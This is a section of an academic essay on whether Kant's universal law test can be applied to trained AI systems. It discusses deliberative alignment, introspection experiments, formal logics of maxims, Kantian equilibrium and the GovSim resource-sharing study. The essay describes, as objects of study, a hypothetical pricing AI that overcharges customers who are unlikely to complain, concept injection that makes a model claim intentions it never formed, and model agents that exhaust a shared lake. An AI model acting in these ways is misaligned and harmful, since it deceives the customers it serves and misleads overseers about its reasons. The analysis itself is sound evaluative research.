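Some developers train models on written principles, so that the model can cite the principle on which it supposedly acts. "Deliberative Alignment" (Guan et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's method of the same name. OpenAI gave a model the text of a safety policy and had it reason about requests with the policy in the prompt. It kept the examples that a second model judged to follow the policy well, removed the policy from their prompts, and trained the model on them. It then rewarded the model for answers that complied with the policy. The trained model can recall the relevant rules in its chain of thought without being shown them.

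Unlike the moon, the system represents the rule before it acts, and that representation may help produce the act. An evaluator can check whether it does by altering the system's reasoning. But the training rewards compliance with the current policy, and a system that had adopted the policy as its own would cite it in the same places as one that had only learned to recite and apply it.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 explains the reasons for many of its principles, and Anthropic hopes that Claude will endorse them on reflection. Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement, so it doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the principles are right. Stated endorsement isn't strong evidence of adoption either, since a model might say "I endorse this" just as often without having adopted the principle.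 Similarly, Mandle argues that a person who professes a maxim of helping others but never helps anyone hasn't adopted it, whatever she says or believes.

A written principle can still affect behavior that the training didn't cover. In the workspace experiment, training Claude Haiku 4.5 only on ethical reflections made it more honest. But the researchers chose that principle, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could improve on it.

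To test whether a system can revise a principle, an evaluator could use a case where the principle gives the wrong result. Suppose the pricing system's instructions say to charge everyone the list price, because customers should pay what the goods are worth, but one lamp's list price is mistakenly set at double its worth. A system that only recites the rule will charge the list price and cite the rule, while one that can revise it might conclude that list prices apply unless they are mistaken, and charge what the lamp is worth. The evaluator then asks the system to price a carpet listed at half its worth. If the system has revised its principle for the reason given, it should correct this price too, even though the customer won't like it. If it lowers mistaken prices but never raises them, it is probably trying to please the customer.

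The researcher should also give the model bad reasons for revising the rule. If the model changes the rule after 80 percent of good arguments and 75 percent of irrelevant ones of the same length and tone, it is mostly yielding to pressure. Rates of 80 and 5 percent would be much better evidence that it responds to reasons.

Even then, a model's revision of a principle lasts only for that conversation, unless other software stores the new version or the developer trains the model on it. A merchant who changes a rule, by contrast, usually still remembers the change the next day. An evaluator may therefore find that the capacity for revision belongs to a single conversation, or to the model together with its stored notes, rather than to the weights.

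### Detecting what is going on inside

A system needs some access to what determines its choices in order to revise the principle it acts on. Without that access, it may revise the principle it cites while still acting on a different one. Models' reports of their trained preferences suggest that they have partial access, but a model could learn to give accurate reports without observing anything in itself.

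Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The model couldn't have inferred the concept from the conversation because the concept didn't appear there.

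In another experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he had also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The model evidently drew on something in its earlier states to answer, so someone who tampers with those states can make it claim an intention it never formed.

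These results concern single concepts, and the model's detection was unreliable. They bear at most on the first part of what Korsgaard describes, bringing an impulse into view. A model could detect the concept "complaint" without assessing whether the risk of a complaint is a good reason to lower the price. An evaluator could combine the two kinds of experiment by strengthening the system's internal representation of that risk, asking the system what is influencing its price, and then asking whether that influence is justified. If the system identified the influence, rejected it on relevant grounds and charged a price that no longer depended on it, that would be evidence of the capacity Mandle requires, which Lindsey's experiments did not test.

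### What can be attributed under each requirement

If conformity is enough, an evaluator can attribute honesty to the pricing system once its choices, and where necessary its internals, support that principle over rival principles. The arguments from freedom and feeling don't affect this attribution. She should describe honesty as a principle the system follows, because a Kantian reader will otherwise take "maxim" to imply that the system is responsible for it.

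If the system must also have the capacity to reflect and revise, she needs results from tests like those with the mistaken list prices. Citing a rule does not show this capacity, and neither does arguing well for changing the rule if the prices then stay the same. She also has to say what has the capacity, because a shop assistant that can revise its rule only within a conversation loses the revision when the conversation ends. Readers who accept Fedotova's premise will reject the attribution whatever the test results are.

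Endorsement is the hardest requirement to establish, because training can directly teach a system to say it endorses a principle. If endorsing a principle only means keeping it when one could have rejected it, evidence that the system could have rejected it is most of the evidence needed. But present methods can't establish endorsement in a network if it requires feeling the force of a command, as Schönecker's account of duty does.

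The evaluator can state separately how confident she is that the system meets each requirement. She might be 90 percent confident that it conforms to honesty, 30 percent confident that it can also revise that principle for good reasons, and 5 percent confident that it has also endorsed the principle. The figures cannot rise from one requirement to the next, since each includes the one before. A shop owner who wants to predict prices needs the first figure, while someone who wants to know whether the system could be persuaded to give up a bad rule permanently needs the second.

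## Applying the universal law test when the maxim is only partly known

After all these tests, an evaluator may still have two or three candidate maxims that she can't rule out. Kant's universal law test applies only to a complete maxim, so she can't use it on one she only partly knows. But she can test each candidate separately, and if the verdicts agree, she doesn't need to know which candidate is right.

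### What the test needs as input

Two attempts to write the universal law test in formal logic show what someone must supply to apply it. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) represents a maxim as three parts (*C*, *A*, *G*), meaning that in circumstances *C*, one does act *A* for goal *G*. An agent wills the maxim if she does *A* in every possible world where *C* holds. The maxim is effective if *G* comes about when she wills it and not otherwise. Singh's rule prohibits the maxim if it would no longer be effective when everyone wills it. The rule follows Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant, on which a maxim fails if its universal adoption would thwart the agent's own purpose.

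Singh added this rule to a logic of obligation and used a theorem prover to check the result. She found the rule led to inconsistency unless it applied only to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances contain neither the act nor the goal. "When I eat breakfast, eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast" is not well-formed and couldn't guide anyone's choice.

The goal can change the verdict even when the act is the same. A liar and a joker both knowingly say something false, but only the liar's goal requires someone to believe it. The prover derived that the lie is impermissible and the joke permissible, assuming that nobody would believe a false statement that everyone made.

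Singh's definition of willing doesn't include the maxim's goal. A merchant who would charge the fair price in every possible sale therefore counts as willing both the honesty maxim and the reputation maxim, because the two specify the same circumstances and act. The logic can be used to evaluate either maxim, but not to determine which one he acts on.

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, reduces the maxim to an act and a purpose, leaving out the circumstances because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. The universal version is that everyone who wills the purpose does the act. If an agent can't will both this law and her own maxim without contradiction, the maxim fails the test.

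In one example, Karli wants to get money for travel by falsely promising Jan that she will repay it. The proof uses three assumptions: someone else also wants money for travel, a promise gets money only if the other person believes it, and people believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. With these, the logic proves that Karli wills both that her promise will get her the money and that it won't. The third assumption is too strong, since people still trust promises to repay even though some borrowers break them. Olson acknowledges that the logic would need words like "most" and "few" to express this.

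Neither system discovers maxims. Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem, and Olson assumes that some other process has formulated them properly. A badly formulated maxim can reverse the test's verdict. As Olson points out, a murderer also destroys a collection of cells, and a maxim that described the act only in those terms might pass the test.

### Principles from logic and facts from learning

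Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid in which people state the moral principles in logic and machine learning supplies only facts. They test an "action plan", which consists of an act and the reasons that the agent takes to justify it. A thief's plan might be to steal an item on display because he would like to have it and can get away with taking it. If *C* stands for the reasons, *A* for the act and *a* for the agent, the plan passes only if

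◇<sub>a</sub> *P*(∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒<sub>x</sub> *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*)).

The arrow means that the agent takes *C* to justify *A*, *P* means that something is physically possible, and ◇<sub>a</sub> means that the agent can rationally believe it. The thief would have to believe that everyone could have his plan while he still got away with the theft. He can't rationally believe this if shops would respond with better security. A learning system could help answer the factual question of whether they would, using shop owners' responses. Kim and colleagues don't let it learn the principles too, because what people do doesn't establish what they ought to do.

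McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that a machine would have to judge what is rational to believe, understand what agents think justifies their acts, and imagine a world in which everyone acted the same way. He doubted that any AI system of the time could do this. His doubt is now dated, since language models answer such questions readily, though not always correctly.

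His point about agents' reasons still matters when the agent is a trained network, because the arrow stands for what the evaluator doesn't know. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the part of the system that makes ethical decisions to consist of written rules. They mention that researchers can derive rules that approximate a learned system's outputs. But such rules would only give the conditions under which the system acts, without showing which of them it treats as reasons.

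McDonald also objects that the hybrid tests only whether a universal practice is impossible. Kant accepts that a world in which nobody helps anyone is possible, but says that we can't rationally will it. Olson's logic does cover this case, on the grounds that Karli must be alive to will anything and nobody stays alive without some help. A pricing system has no comparable need, so it is unclear what the system could be irrational to will. For a network, an evaluator can more easily check whether universal adoption of the maxim would defeat the maxim's own end.

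Even then, a maxim that passes the test may still be wrong. McDonald imagines a society where everyone agrees that, when a crash is unavoidable, a self-driving car may swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save its passengers. He argues that this policy satisfies the principle based on Kant's test, as well as the principles of utility and autonomy that Kim and colleagues add to it. But he considers the policy wrong because it treats the pedestrians merely as means.

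### Testing several candidates

The evaluator can apply the test to a trained system in three steps:

1. List the live candidates, giving the circumstances, act and end of each.
2. Run the test on each candidate, using the same assumptions about how people would respond.
3. Report whether all candidates pass, all fail, or the verdicts differ.

All candidate maxims pass in the example of the honest merchant and the merchant who is fond of his customers. Their maxims differ only in the incentive, which neither Singh nor Olson includes in a maxim. If every merchant charged the fair price for its own sake, customers would still pay it, so both maxims pass. An evaluator who can't tell the two motives apart can still report that the maxim is permissible.

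Sometimes every candidate maxim fails the test. Suppose a system falsely tells customers that only one lamp is left, and the evaluator can't tell whether it does this to sell the lamp sooner or to get a higher price. Either goal requires customers to believe the statement, and they wouldn't if every seller said it. Singh's proof about lying covers any maxim that combines a known falsehood with a goal that depends on someone believing it, so the evaluator doesn't need a complete list of the system's possible goals.

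Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the corresponding condition for inferring rewards from data. Ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For maxims, let *E*(*M*) be the evidence that maxim *M* would produce and *V*(*M*) the verdict on it. Underdetermination is harmless if, for any two candidates,

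*E*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) = *E*(*M*<sub>2</sub>) implies *V*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) = *V*(*M*<sub>2</sub>).

Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data. So if two maxims predict the same sales records but get different verdicts, the evaluator can't decide between them by analyzing those records further and needs a new observation.

Even if every candidate maxim on the list gets the same verdict, a missing candidate could get a different one. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant's Universalizability Tests* argues that passing Kant's test shows only that people may act on a maxim, not that they must. A pass also does not show that the act has moral worth, which Kant denies to the merchant who acts only from fondness for his customers.

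A bare rule, such as charging the list price, doesn't include an end, or purpose, so the evaluator should report that the test doesn't apply to it. If she adds that the system charges the list price for its own sake, she turns the rule into something like the honest merchant's maxim without any evidence for it.

When the verdicts differ, she should report her confidence in each. Suppose she is 60 percent confident in a candidate that passes, 30 percent in one that fails, and 10 percent in a bare rule. Counting the candidates on each side would be misleading, because she could change the count by splitting one candidate into several similar ones. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim* gives the example of 31 maxims, one for each degree from 55 to 85, of sometimes setting the thermostat to that temperature. Presumably they all pass or all fail.

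### The verdict on the pricing system

In the 20 sales with children, the pricing system charged the posted price, which was also the fair price, whenever the request said "child". It often charged more when only the account field gave the customer's age. Suppose two candidates remain:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | The system recognizes the customer as a child | The system is making any sale |
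| Act | Charge the posted price | Charge the posted price if a complaint is likely, and otherwise whatever the customer will bear |
| End | The child isn't exploited | As much profit as possible |
| Incentive | Exploiting children is unfair | Profit |
| If everyone acted on it | Children would still pay the posted price | Customers would expect to pay too much and would check and object |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

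Under candidate B, the word "child" leads to the posted price because it signals a likely complaint. B fails the universal law test because it depends on customers who pay more than the posted price without complaining. Most of them presumably assume that everyone pays the same. If every seller acted on B, customers would know that prices differ, and sellers could no longer profit from their silence.

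This verdict depends on an assumption about what customers believe. In a market where everyone openly haggles, sellers charge each customer as much as they will pay, and the practice survives. So B may pass this version of the test if the shop tells customers that prices vary from person to person. The evaluator can ask customers whether they thought they were paying the posted price, and whether they would have paid more if they had known that others paid less. Kim and colleagues leave facts of this kind to observation.

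The two candidates also cover different sales, since A applies only to recognized children and doesn't explain the six inflated prices. If A is correct, the system may have a second maxim of charging everyone else as much as they will pay, which would fail the test for the same reason as B. The overcharging would then fail whether A or B is correct, and only the maxim behind the posted prices would remain in doubt. If the six prices instead came from an association with the wording, there would be no maxim behind them to test.

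Even if the system does act on B and B fails the test, it doesn't follow that the system was wrong to charge a child the posted price. In *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, Hoesch and Sticker (2021) discuss Derek Parfit's objection that an egoist who pays his debts acts on a bad maxim but does nothing wrong by paying them. They reply that a verdict on a maxim also covers what the person would do in other circumstances. An egoist who takes medicine for a cold may harm nobody, but he would take it even if someone else needed it to survive. Similarly, a system acting on B charges this child fairly but would overcharge her if it expected no complaint. The shop owner can therefore accept the 14 posted prices and still have good reason to worry about the next sale.

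### The next observation

The evaluator can separate A from B by making sure that even an inflated price will bring no complaint. The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if another act would be just as good for it once that act was also certain to produce the outcome. If the system charges children the posted price only to avoid complaints, it has no reason to keep doing so once an inflated price is equally certain to bring none. The price should therefore rise under B but not under A.

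The evaluator had described the customers in the 20 sales as unable to complain, but a system acting on B might still expect a complaint from a child's parents. She now has to rule out those complaints too, and check that the system's own estimate of the risk falls. If the price then rises, avoiding complaints was a reason for the posted price, but it may not have been the only one. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and who would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits.

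Their tests of GPT-4 also show how such an experiment can mislead. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had aimed to get him help. In another test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make the explosive. More likely, the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

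A promise that nobody will complain could likewise look like an invitation to cheat or a test. The evaluator should therefore also test the opposite case, using adults who often post reviews of shops. B predicts they will get the posted price more often than other adults, while A gives no reason to expect a difference.

### Who writes the list

A critic can object that the evaluator decides the verdict when she writes the list of candidate maxims. She could add circumstances to a candidate until it passes, or leave out one that would fail. Kantians call the first problem the tailoring objection. Singh's example is the maxim of lying for easy money when one's name is John Doe, which passes her version of the test although it shouldn't.

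It helps to settle the list of candidate maxims before anyone runs the universal law test. If the evaluator adds a candidate later, she should collect new evidence for it before she checks whether it passes. It also helps if one person writes the list and another runs the test without knowing which candidate the first person favors.

Checking for counterfactual support removes tailored circumstances from a maxim. Suppose the shop's lawyer proposes that the system's maxim is to charge what customers will bear only when selling lamps on a Tuesday. If the system does the same with carpets on a Friday, neither the lamps nor the Tuesday belongs in the maxim. Kim and colleagues similarly state an agent's reasons as generally as the agent takes them to apply. In their example, a thief steals a watch but would have taken something else for the same reasons, so his maxim concerns any item in a shop.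 An evaluator may have to rely on a person's stated reasons, but with a network, the evaluator can vary each circumstance and drop those that make no difference.

Olson's remedy of leaving out all circumstances goes too far for the pricing system, since A depends on the customer being a child. The remedy also doesn't fully remove circumstances. Olson contrasts murder with a surgeon cutting into a willing patient, and the patient's willingness is a circumstance included in the description of the act.

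If a system really acts on a narrow maxim, such as overcharging only customers named John Doe, the evaluator should test that maxim as it stands. It may still fail, because if every seller acted on it, people named John Doe would learn to check their bills. Singh's liar passes because her proof assumes only that people stop believing a statement when everyone lies about it. If lenders could also learn to distrust one group, the liar's maxim would defeat itself too.

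These safeguards help less against omissions. Someone who suspects that the evaluator has left out an unwelcome candidate maxim can propose it for testing like the others, but no procedure guarantees that anyone will think of it.

### Testing written principles or the developer's maxim

An evaluator who can't narrow her list could instead test the written principles given to the system. The shop might instruct the system to charge everyone the posted price so that customers pay what the goods are worth. She can read the act and the end directly, run the test before the system makes any sales, and ask the shop to change the wording if the principle fails. But a pass doesn't establish that the system acts on the principle, because the instructions would pass even if B explained every sale. The instructions may also list acts without their ends, in which case she would have to ask the people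 who wrote them.

She could also test the developer's maxim. Kim and colleagues do this for self-driving ambulances, treating the software's designer as the agent. Their example is a plan to use the siren and lights whenever that gets the ambulance to its destination sooner. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers would probably ignore the siren, and the plan would fail. Here the designer chose the rule that the ambulance follows, so a verdict on the plan also applies to the rule.

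The developer of a trained network chooses the data and the reward, but not the principle that results. The maxim to test is therefore the developer's own maxim about training or selling the system, such as "When I can't tell which maxim my pricing system acts on, I will sell it anyway to earn money sooner." This maxim includes the uncertainty about the system, so the evaluator can test it without resolving that uncertainty. If every developer acted this way, shops would know that any pricing system might cheat their customers. If they would then stop buying such systems, the maxim defeats its purpose. If they would buy them anyway, the evaluator can still ask whether the developer could will such a world, since a developer, unlike a network, is also a customer who could be cheated.

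Testing the developer's maxim preserves much of what Kant had in mind, including an agent who can adopt a principle, answer for it and give it up. But it doesn't produce a verdict on the system itself, so two networks from the same developer get the same verdict even if one charges everyone fairly and the other cheats whoever won't complain. Attribution also remains a problem, because the developer's maxim is hidden too, and a company's staff may have approved the same sale for different reasons.

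## Treating the whole policy as the maxim

An evaluator who can't decide between candidate maxims might try to avoid the choice by applying a version of Kant's test to the policy itself, asking what would happen if every agent in some class ran it. A trained system always has a policy, whether or not it has a maxim, and nobody has to interpret a policy to copy it.

### One agent and every agent

Let *p* be the policy under test, *n* the number of agents in the class, and *q* the policy they follow now. *O*(*p*, *q*, …, *q*) is the outcome when one agent runs *p* and the others keep to *q*, and *O*(*p*, *p*, …, *p*) is the outcome when all *n* run *p*. The evaluator compares the two. If the first is acceptable and the second isn't, one agent can run *p* with an acceptable outcome only because the others don't all run it too.

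Suppose ten agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. In each round, every agent takes some, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Each agent currently takes 4 tons per round. The table shows what happens if some take 10 instead.

| Agents taking 10 | Taken in round 1 | Left | Stock in round 2 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | The stock recovers every round |
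| One | 46 | 54 | 100 | The stock recovers every round |
| Two | 52 | 48 | 96 | The fish run out in round 5 |
| All ten | 100 | 0 | 0 | Nothing is left to take |

Over 12 rounds, a lone agent that takes 10 tons a round gets 120 tons, while each of the others gets 48. If all ten agents take 10, each gets 10 tons in the first round and nothing after that. The policy "take 10" therefore fails. Even two agents running it are enough to empty the lake.

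### An exception for agent 7

The policy "take 10 if I am agent 7, otherwise take 4" passes the test. If all ten agents run it, agent 7 takes 10 tons and the others take 4 each, so 54 tons remain and the stock recovers. Yet the policy allows agent 7 exactly what the test was supposed to forbid. A policy can specify a different action for everything an agent might observe, including its own number, so it can contain any exception.

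Even if the evaluator forbids policies to depend on an agent's number, a policy can still single out an agent by other details. If agent 7 has the only red boat, "take 10 if my boat is red" applies only to agent 7. A network's input is full of such details, and the evaluator can't exclude them all, because some are good reasons for treating agents differently.

A maxim can contain exceptions too, but the liar named John Doe still needs lenders to trust him, whereas agent 7 doesn't need anyone's trust. With a maxim, one can also ask what being agent 7 has to do with the end of the action, but this question has no answer for a policy because a policy doesn't include an end.

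The state of the lake also doesn't show whether one agent is privileged or the agents are taking turns. Suppose the policy is "take 10 when it is my turn, otherwise 4", and one agent has a turn each round. The group again takes 46 tons per round. After ten rounds each agent has 46 tons, whereas under the policy that favors agent 7, that agent has 100 and the others have 40 each. An evaluator who records individual catches will see the difference, but she needs a standard of fairness to object to it, and imagining that everyone runs the policy doesn't provide one.

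### What a policy lacks and what it includes

When all ten agents take 10 tons, they empty the lake. That is bad but not contradictory, and whether it defeats the policy's purpose depends on the purpose. If the agents fish to eat all year, the maxim fails because universal adoption leaves them without fish. If they follow the same policy to clear the lake of an invasive species, the maxim passes because universal adoption achieves that in one round.

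The evaluator can supply an end from outside, such as the reward used in training, the purpose stated in the system's instructions, or what the people who depend on the lake want, and report that the policy would defeat this end if everyone ran it. That finding is useful, but it is about the policy as a means to somebody's end. To claim that the end belongs to the system, she needs all the evidence that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

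A whole policy also covers too much for one verdict. The same language model may fish recklessly and translate well. To test only the fishing, the evaluator can define a policy that matches *p* in a set of circumstances *C* and the present policy *q* everywhere else:

*p*<sub>C</sub>(*a* | *h*) = *p*(*a* | *h*) if *h* is in *C*, and *q*(*a* | *h*) otherwise.

She then has to choose the circumstances *C* and supply an end. In doing so she constructs the maxim herself, and a critic can question each choice just as he could question her list of candidates.

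Another way to narrow the policy is to replace it with a short rule that predicts most of its choices. "Take 4" predicts 90 percent of the choices under the agent 7 policy, and it passes, but it leaves out the only part anybody would object to. If the evaluator simplifies agent 7's conduct instead, she gets "take 10", which fails, so the verdict depends largely on how she simplifies. She could require a rule to predict at least 95 percent of choices, which would exclude "take 4" here, but a policy with one privileged agent in a hundred would still pass.

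A policy also includes the system's mistakes. Suppose each agent means to take 4 tons but misreads the instructions in 1 percent of rounds and takes 10. If the agents err independently, this does almost no harm, because a single mistake leaves enough fish and two in the same round are rare. If the agents are copies that receive the same input and misread it together, all ten take 10 tons and empty the lake. The chance of this within 12 rounds is 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11 percent.

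Kant would not count a misreading as part of anyone's maxim, which is a good reason not to call the policy a maxim. But that doesn't justify leaving the mistakes out of the comparison, because people who live off the lake go hungry whether or not a mistake is the cause.

The result also depends on who belongs to the class. The lake survives if one agent in ten runs "take 10", but not if two do. Kant doesn't have to choose a class, because he thinks the moral law holds for every rational being. For a trained system, the class might be the copies of one model, all the systems that do the same job, or everyone who fishes in the lake, so the evaluator has to state which she means.

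### Kantian equilibrium and Homo moralis

Economists have developed similar comparisons for choosing strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. If the other nine agents take 4 tons each, a player who reasons this way will notice that she can take 14 and the lake will still recover. *Kantian optimization* (Roemer, 2015) proposes that each player instead ask what she would like everyone to do. Players keep their ordinary preferences, so they needn't be altruists.

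In a simple Kantian equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy that would be best for her if all players chose it. If the fishing has no last round, that is 5 tons each, the most the lake can bear. When players have different preferences, they usually won't agree on one strategy, and a simple equilibrium generally doesn't exist. Roemer (2018) therefore also defines a multiplicative version. If *E*<sub>i</sub> is player *i*'s strategy and *V*<sub>i</sub> her payoff, the strategies are in multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if, for every player,

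*V*<sub>i</sub>(*rE*<sub>1</sub>, …, *rE*<sub>n</sub>) is highest at *r* = 1.

Roemer's theorem is about equilibria in which no player would want all the players to scale their actions up or down by the same factor. In strictly monotone games, where more of one player's action always helps the others or always harms them, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one player better off without making another worse off.

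An efficient outcome can still privilege one agent. Suppose agent 7 takes 14 tons and the others take 4 each, for a total of 50. If everyone took 10 percent more, the fish would eventually run out, and if everyone took 10 percent less, they would all have less to eat. If each agent cares about its average catch over an endless series of rounds, none of them wants everyone to rescale, so this is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium and the exception for agent 7 passes the test again.

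When agents' situations differ, it may also be unclear what it would mean for the others to behave "like" one of them. Grillo (2026) addresses this related difficulty in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* by counting strategies as alike if they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. Under equal division, two agents who would get 10 and 20 tons without cooperation behave alike if they end up with 40 and 50. An evaluator who universalizes a whole policy doesn't need such a definition, because all the agents run the same function. But running the same function is so weak a standard that agent 7 and its neighbors count as behaving alike.

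Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, put the Kantian comparison into the preferences themselves. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff to someone who plays *x* against a partner who plays *y*. Their *Homo moralis* maximizes

*u*<sub>κ</sub>(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*),

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. The first term is what she actually gets, and the second is what she would get if her partner did the same as she does. At κ = 0 she is purely selfish. At κ = 1 she is *Homo kantiensis*, who ignores what her partner will really do. Alger and Weibull present the second term as an application of Kant's universal law formula.

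Their model concerns pairs, but the formula extends to the lake if *y* stands for what the other nine agents do. Over 12 rounds, taking 10 yields 120 tons if the others take 4, and 10 tons if they also take 10. An agent with degree of morality κ therefore values taking 10 at 120(1 − κ) + 10κ, or 120 − 110κ. She values taking 4 at 48 whatever κ is, because the others already take 4. She therefore takes 4 only if κ is above about 0.65. An agent who weighs selfishness and morality equally values taking 10 at 65, so she would still take 10.

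Alger and Weibull derive these preferences from evolution. When people tend to meet others of their own type, even a rare mutant who plays *x* will meet another such mutant with some probability σ. The mutant's average payoff is then (1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*), where *y* is what the residents play. Residents with κ = σ already maximize this quantity, so no mutant can do better. Their morality is stable because of the payoff it brings, which Kant would not have accepted as a reason for it.

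### Payoffs and contradictions

These theories take payoffs as given. A player in Roemer's model knows what she wants and is looking for a strategy, whereas the evaluator of a network already has the strategy but doesn't know what goals the network has, if any.

Even when the ends are known, comparing payoffs and looking for contradictions can give different results. If every agent took 3 tons, they could continue forever, and no agent's purpose in fishing would be defeated. Kant's test would permit this, but a simple Kantian equilibrium excludes it, because everyone would be better off taking 5. Conversely, the maxim of Kant's borrower would fail even if a world without promises were richer, because his own promise still wouldn't get him the money.

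Comparing payoffs may also favor a policy that destroys the fish stock. Suppose the fishing ends after 12 rounds and nothing that happens later affects anyone's payoff. If all the agents take 5 tons every round, each gets 60. If they take 5 for eleven rounds and 10 in the last, each gets 65, but no fish are left. An evaluator who wants the fish to survive therefore has to assign a value to their survival before comparing the policies.

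### One policy in many copies

When a model is widely used, universal adoption is partly real, because a very large number of people get their answers from the same weights. Suppose 400 shops run the pricing system, and each makes 50 sales a day to children whose age appears only in the account field. If the system overcharges in 60 percent of these sales, as it did in the tests, it will overcharge 12,000 times a day. An evaluator can then observe part of what she would otherwise have to imagine for Kant's test, such as whether customers have started to check their bills in towns where most shops use the system.

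Copies of the system are still only some of all sellers, and they act alike only to a degree. Each shop gives the system its own instructions, and if the system samples at random, two copies may charge different prices for the same sale.

Different models may also behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* evaluated more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. On questions with four options, models that erred independently and chose evenly among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures differed. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a mistake will stay within one company's products, although agreement on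 test questions doesn't establish that two models would set the same prices.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies a similar idea to single requests. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask which response would be best for everyone who might plausibly send it. Because these users have many different intentions, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". For example, most people who ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so answering is probably fine. Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant when someone requests step-by-step instructions for making such a gas.

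The passage also allows for how much harm a response could do. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others, while other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. A simple model shows how the two considerations combine. If a fraction *s* of the senders would each do harm *H*, and each of the rest would gain a benefit *b*, answering does more good than harm when

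(1 − *s*)*b* > *sH*.

With one bad sender in a thousand, the harm would have to be 999 times the benefit before refusing became the better policy.

This exercise resembles the universal law test because it judges a general way of responding rather than a single response. But the 1,000 people only send a message and don't adopt Claude's principle, and the exercise weighs benefits against harms without looking for a contradiction. The exercise is also only a written principle, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the document.

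Another passage comes closer to Kant's false promise. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, partly because Claude talks to so many people that dishonesty which seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in later ones. Suppose a model tells every grieving pet owner that nothing could have saved the animal, whether or not this is true, in order to comfort them. Once people know that the model always does this, its reassurance no longer comforts anyone. The policy defeats its end because every copy of the model follows it, even if nobody else does. This argument works only if the policy includes its end. Without "in order to comfort them", people would still stop believing the statement, but no end would be defeated.

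### Model agents that share a resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, ran an experiment much like the lake example with language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's choices and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. When the lake is full, each agent can therefore take 10 tons without shrinking the next month's stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishing ends. A run lasts at most 12 months.

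All five agents in a standard run used the same language model and received the same explanation of the rules, so the experiment comes close to showing what happens when everyone in the class runs one policy. With most of the models, the resource collapsed. With several, it never lasted past the first month, and even the best model, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in only 53.3 percent of runs. In another version, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish cooperation before they were joined by a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

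| Result for GPT-4o | Standard run | With the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Average total catch or harvest per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of the totals (100 = all equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The newcomer ran on the same model as the other four agents, though it appears to have a different policy. Because an agent's instructions are part of its policy's input, all five agents strictly speaking ran one policy, which included behaving selfishly when told to. An evaluator can say that the newcomer departed from the policy only if she attributes the policy to the model together with its instructions.

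Piatti and colleagues also tested whether thinking about universal adoption would help. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the shared resource would shrink the next month. On average, the resource then lasted 4 months longer, and each agent's total rose by 29 units, about 24 percent of the 120 an agent could sustainably take in a year. These averages leave out Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to test again, and two combinations of model and scenario that had already lasted the full 12 months.

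However, the added sentence both prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone took too much and included the amount that would be too much. Many of the models couldn't reliably work out the sustainable amount, and those that were better at it kept the resource going longer. The improvement may therefore have come from the number rather than from thinking about what would happen if everyone did the same. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling some agents only that each person can take 10 tons from the lake this month without depleting it, and telling others only to imagine that everyone takes as much as they do.

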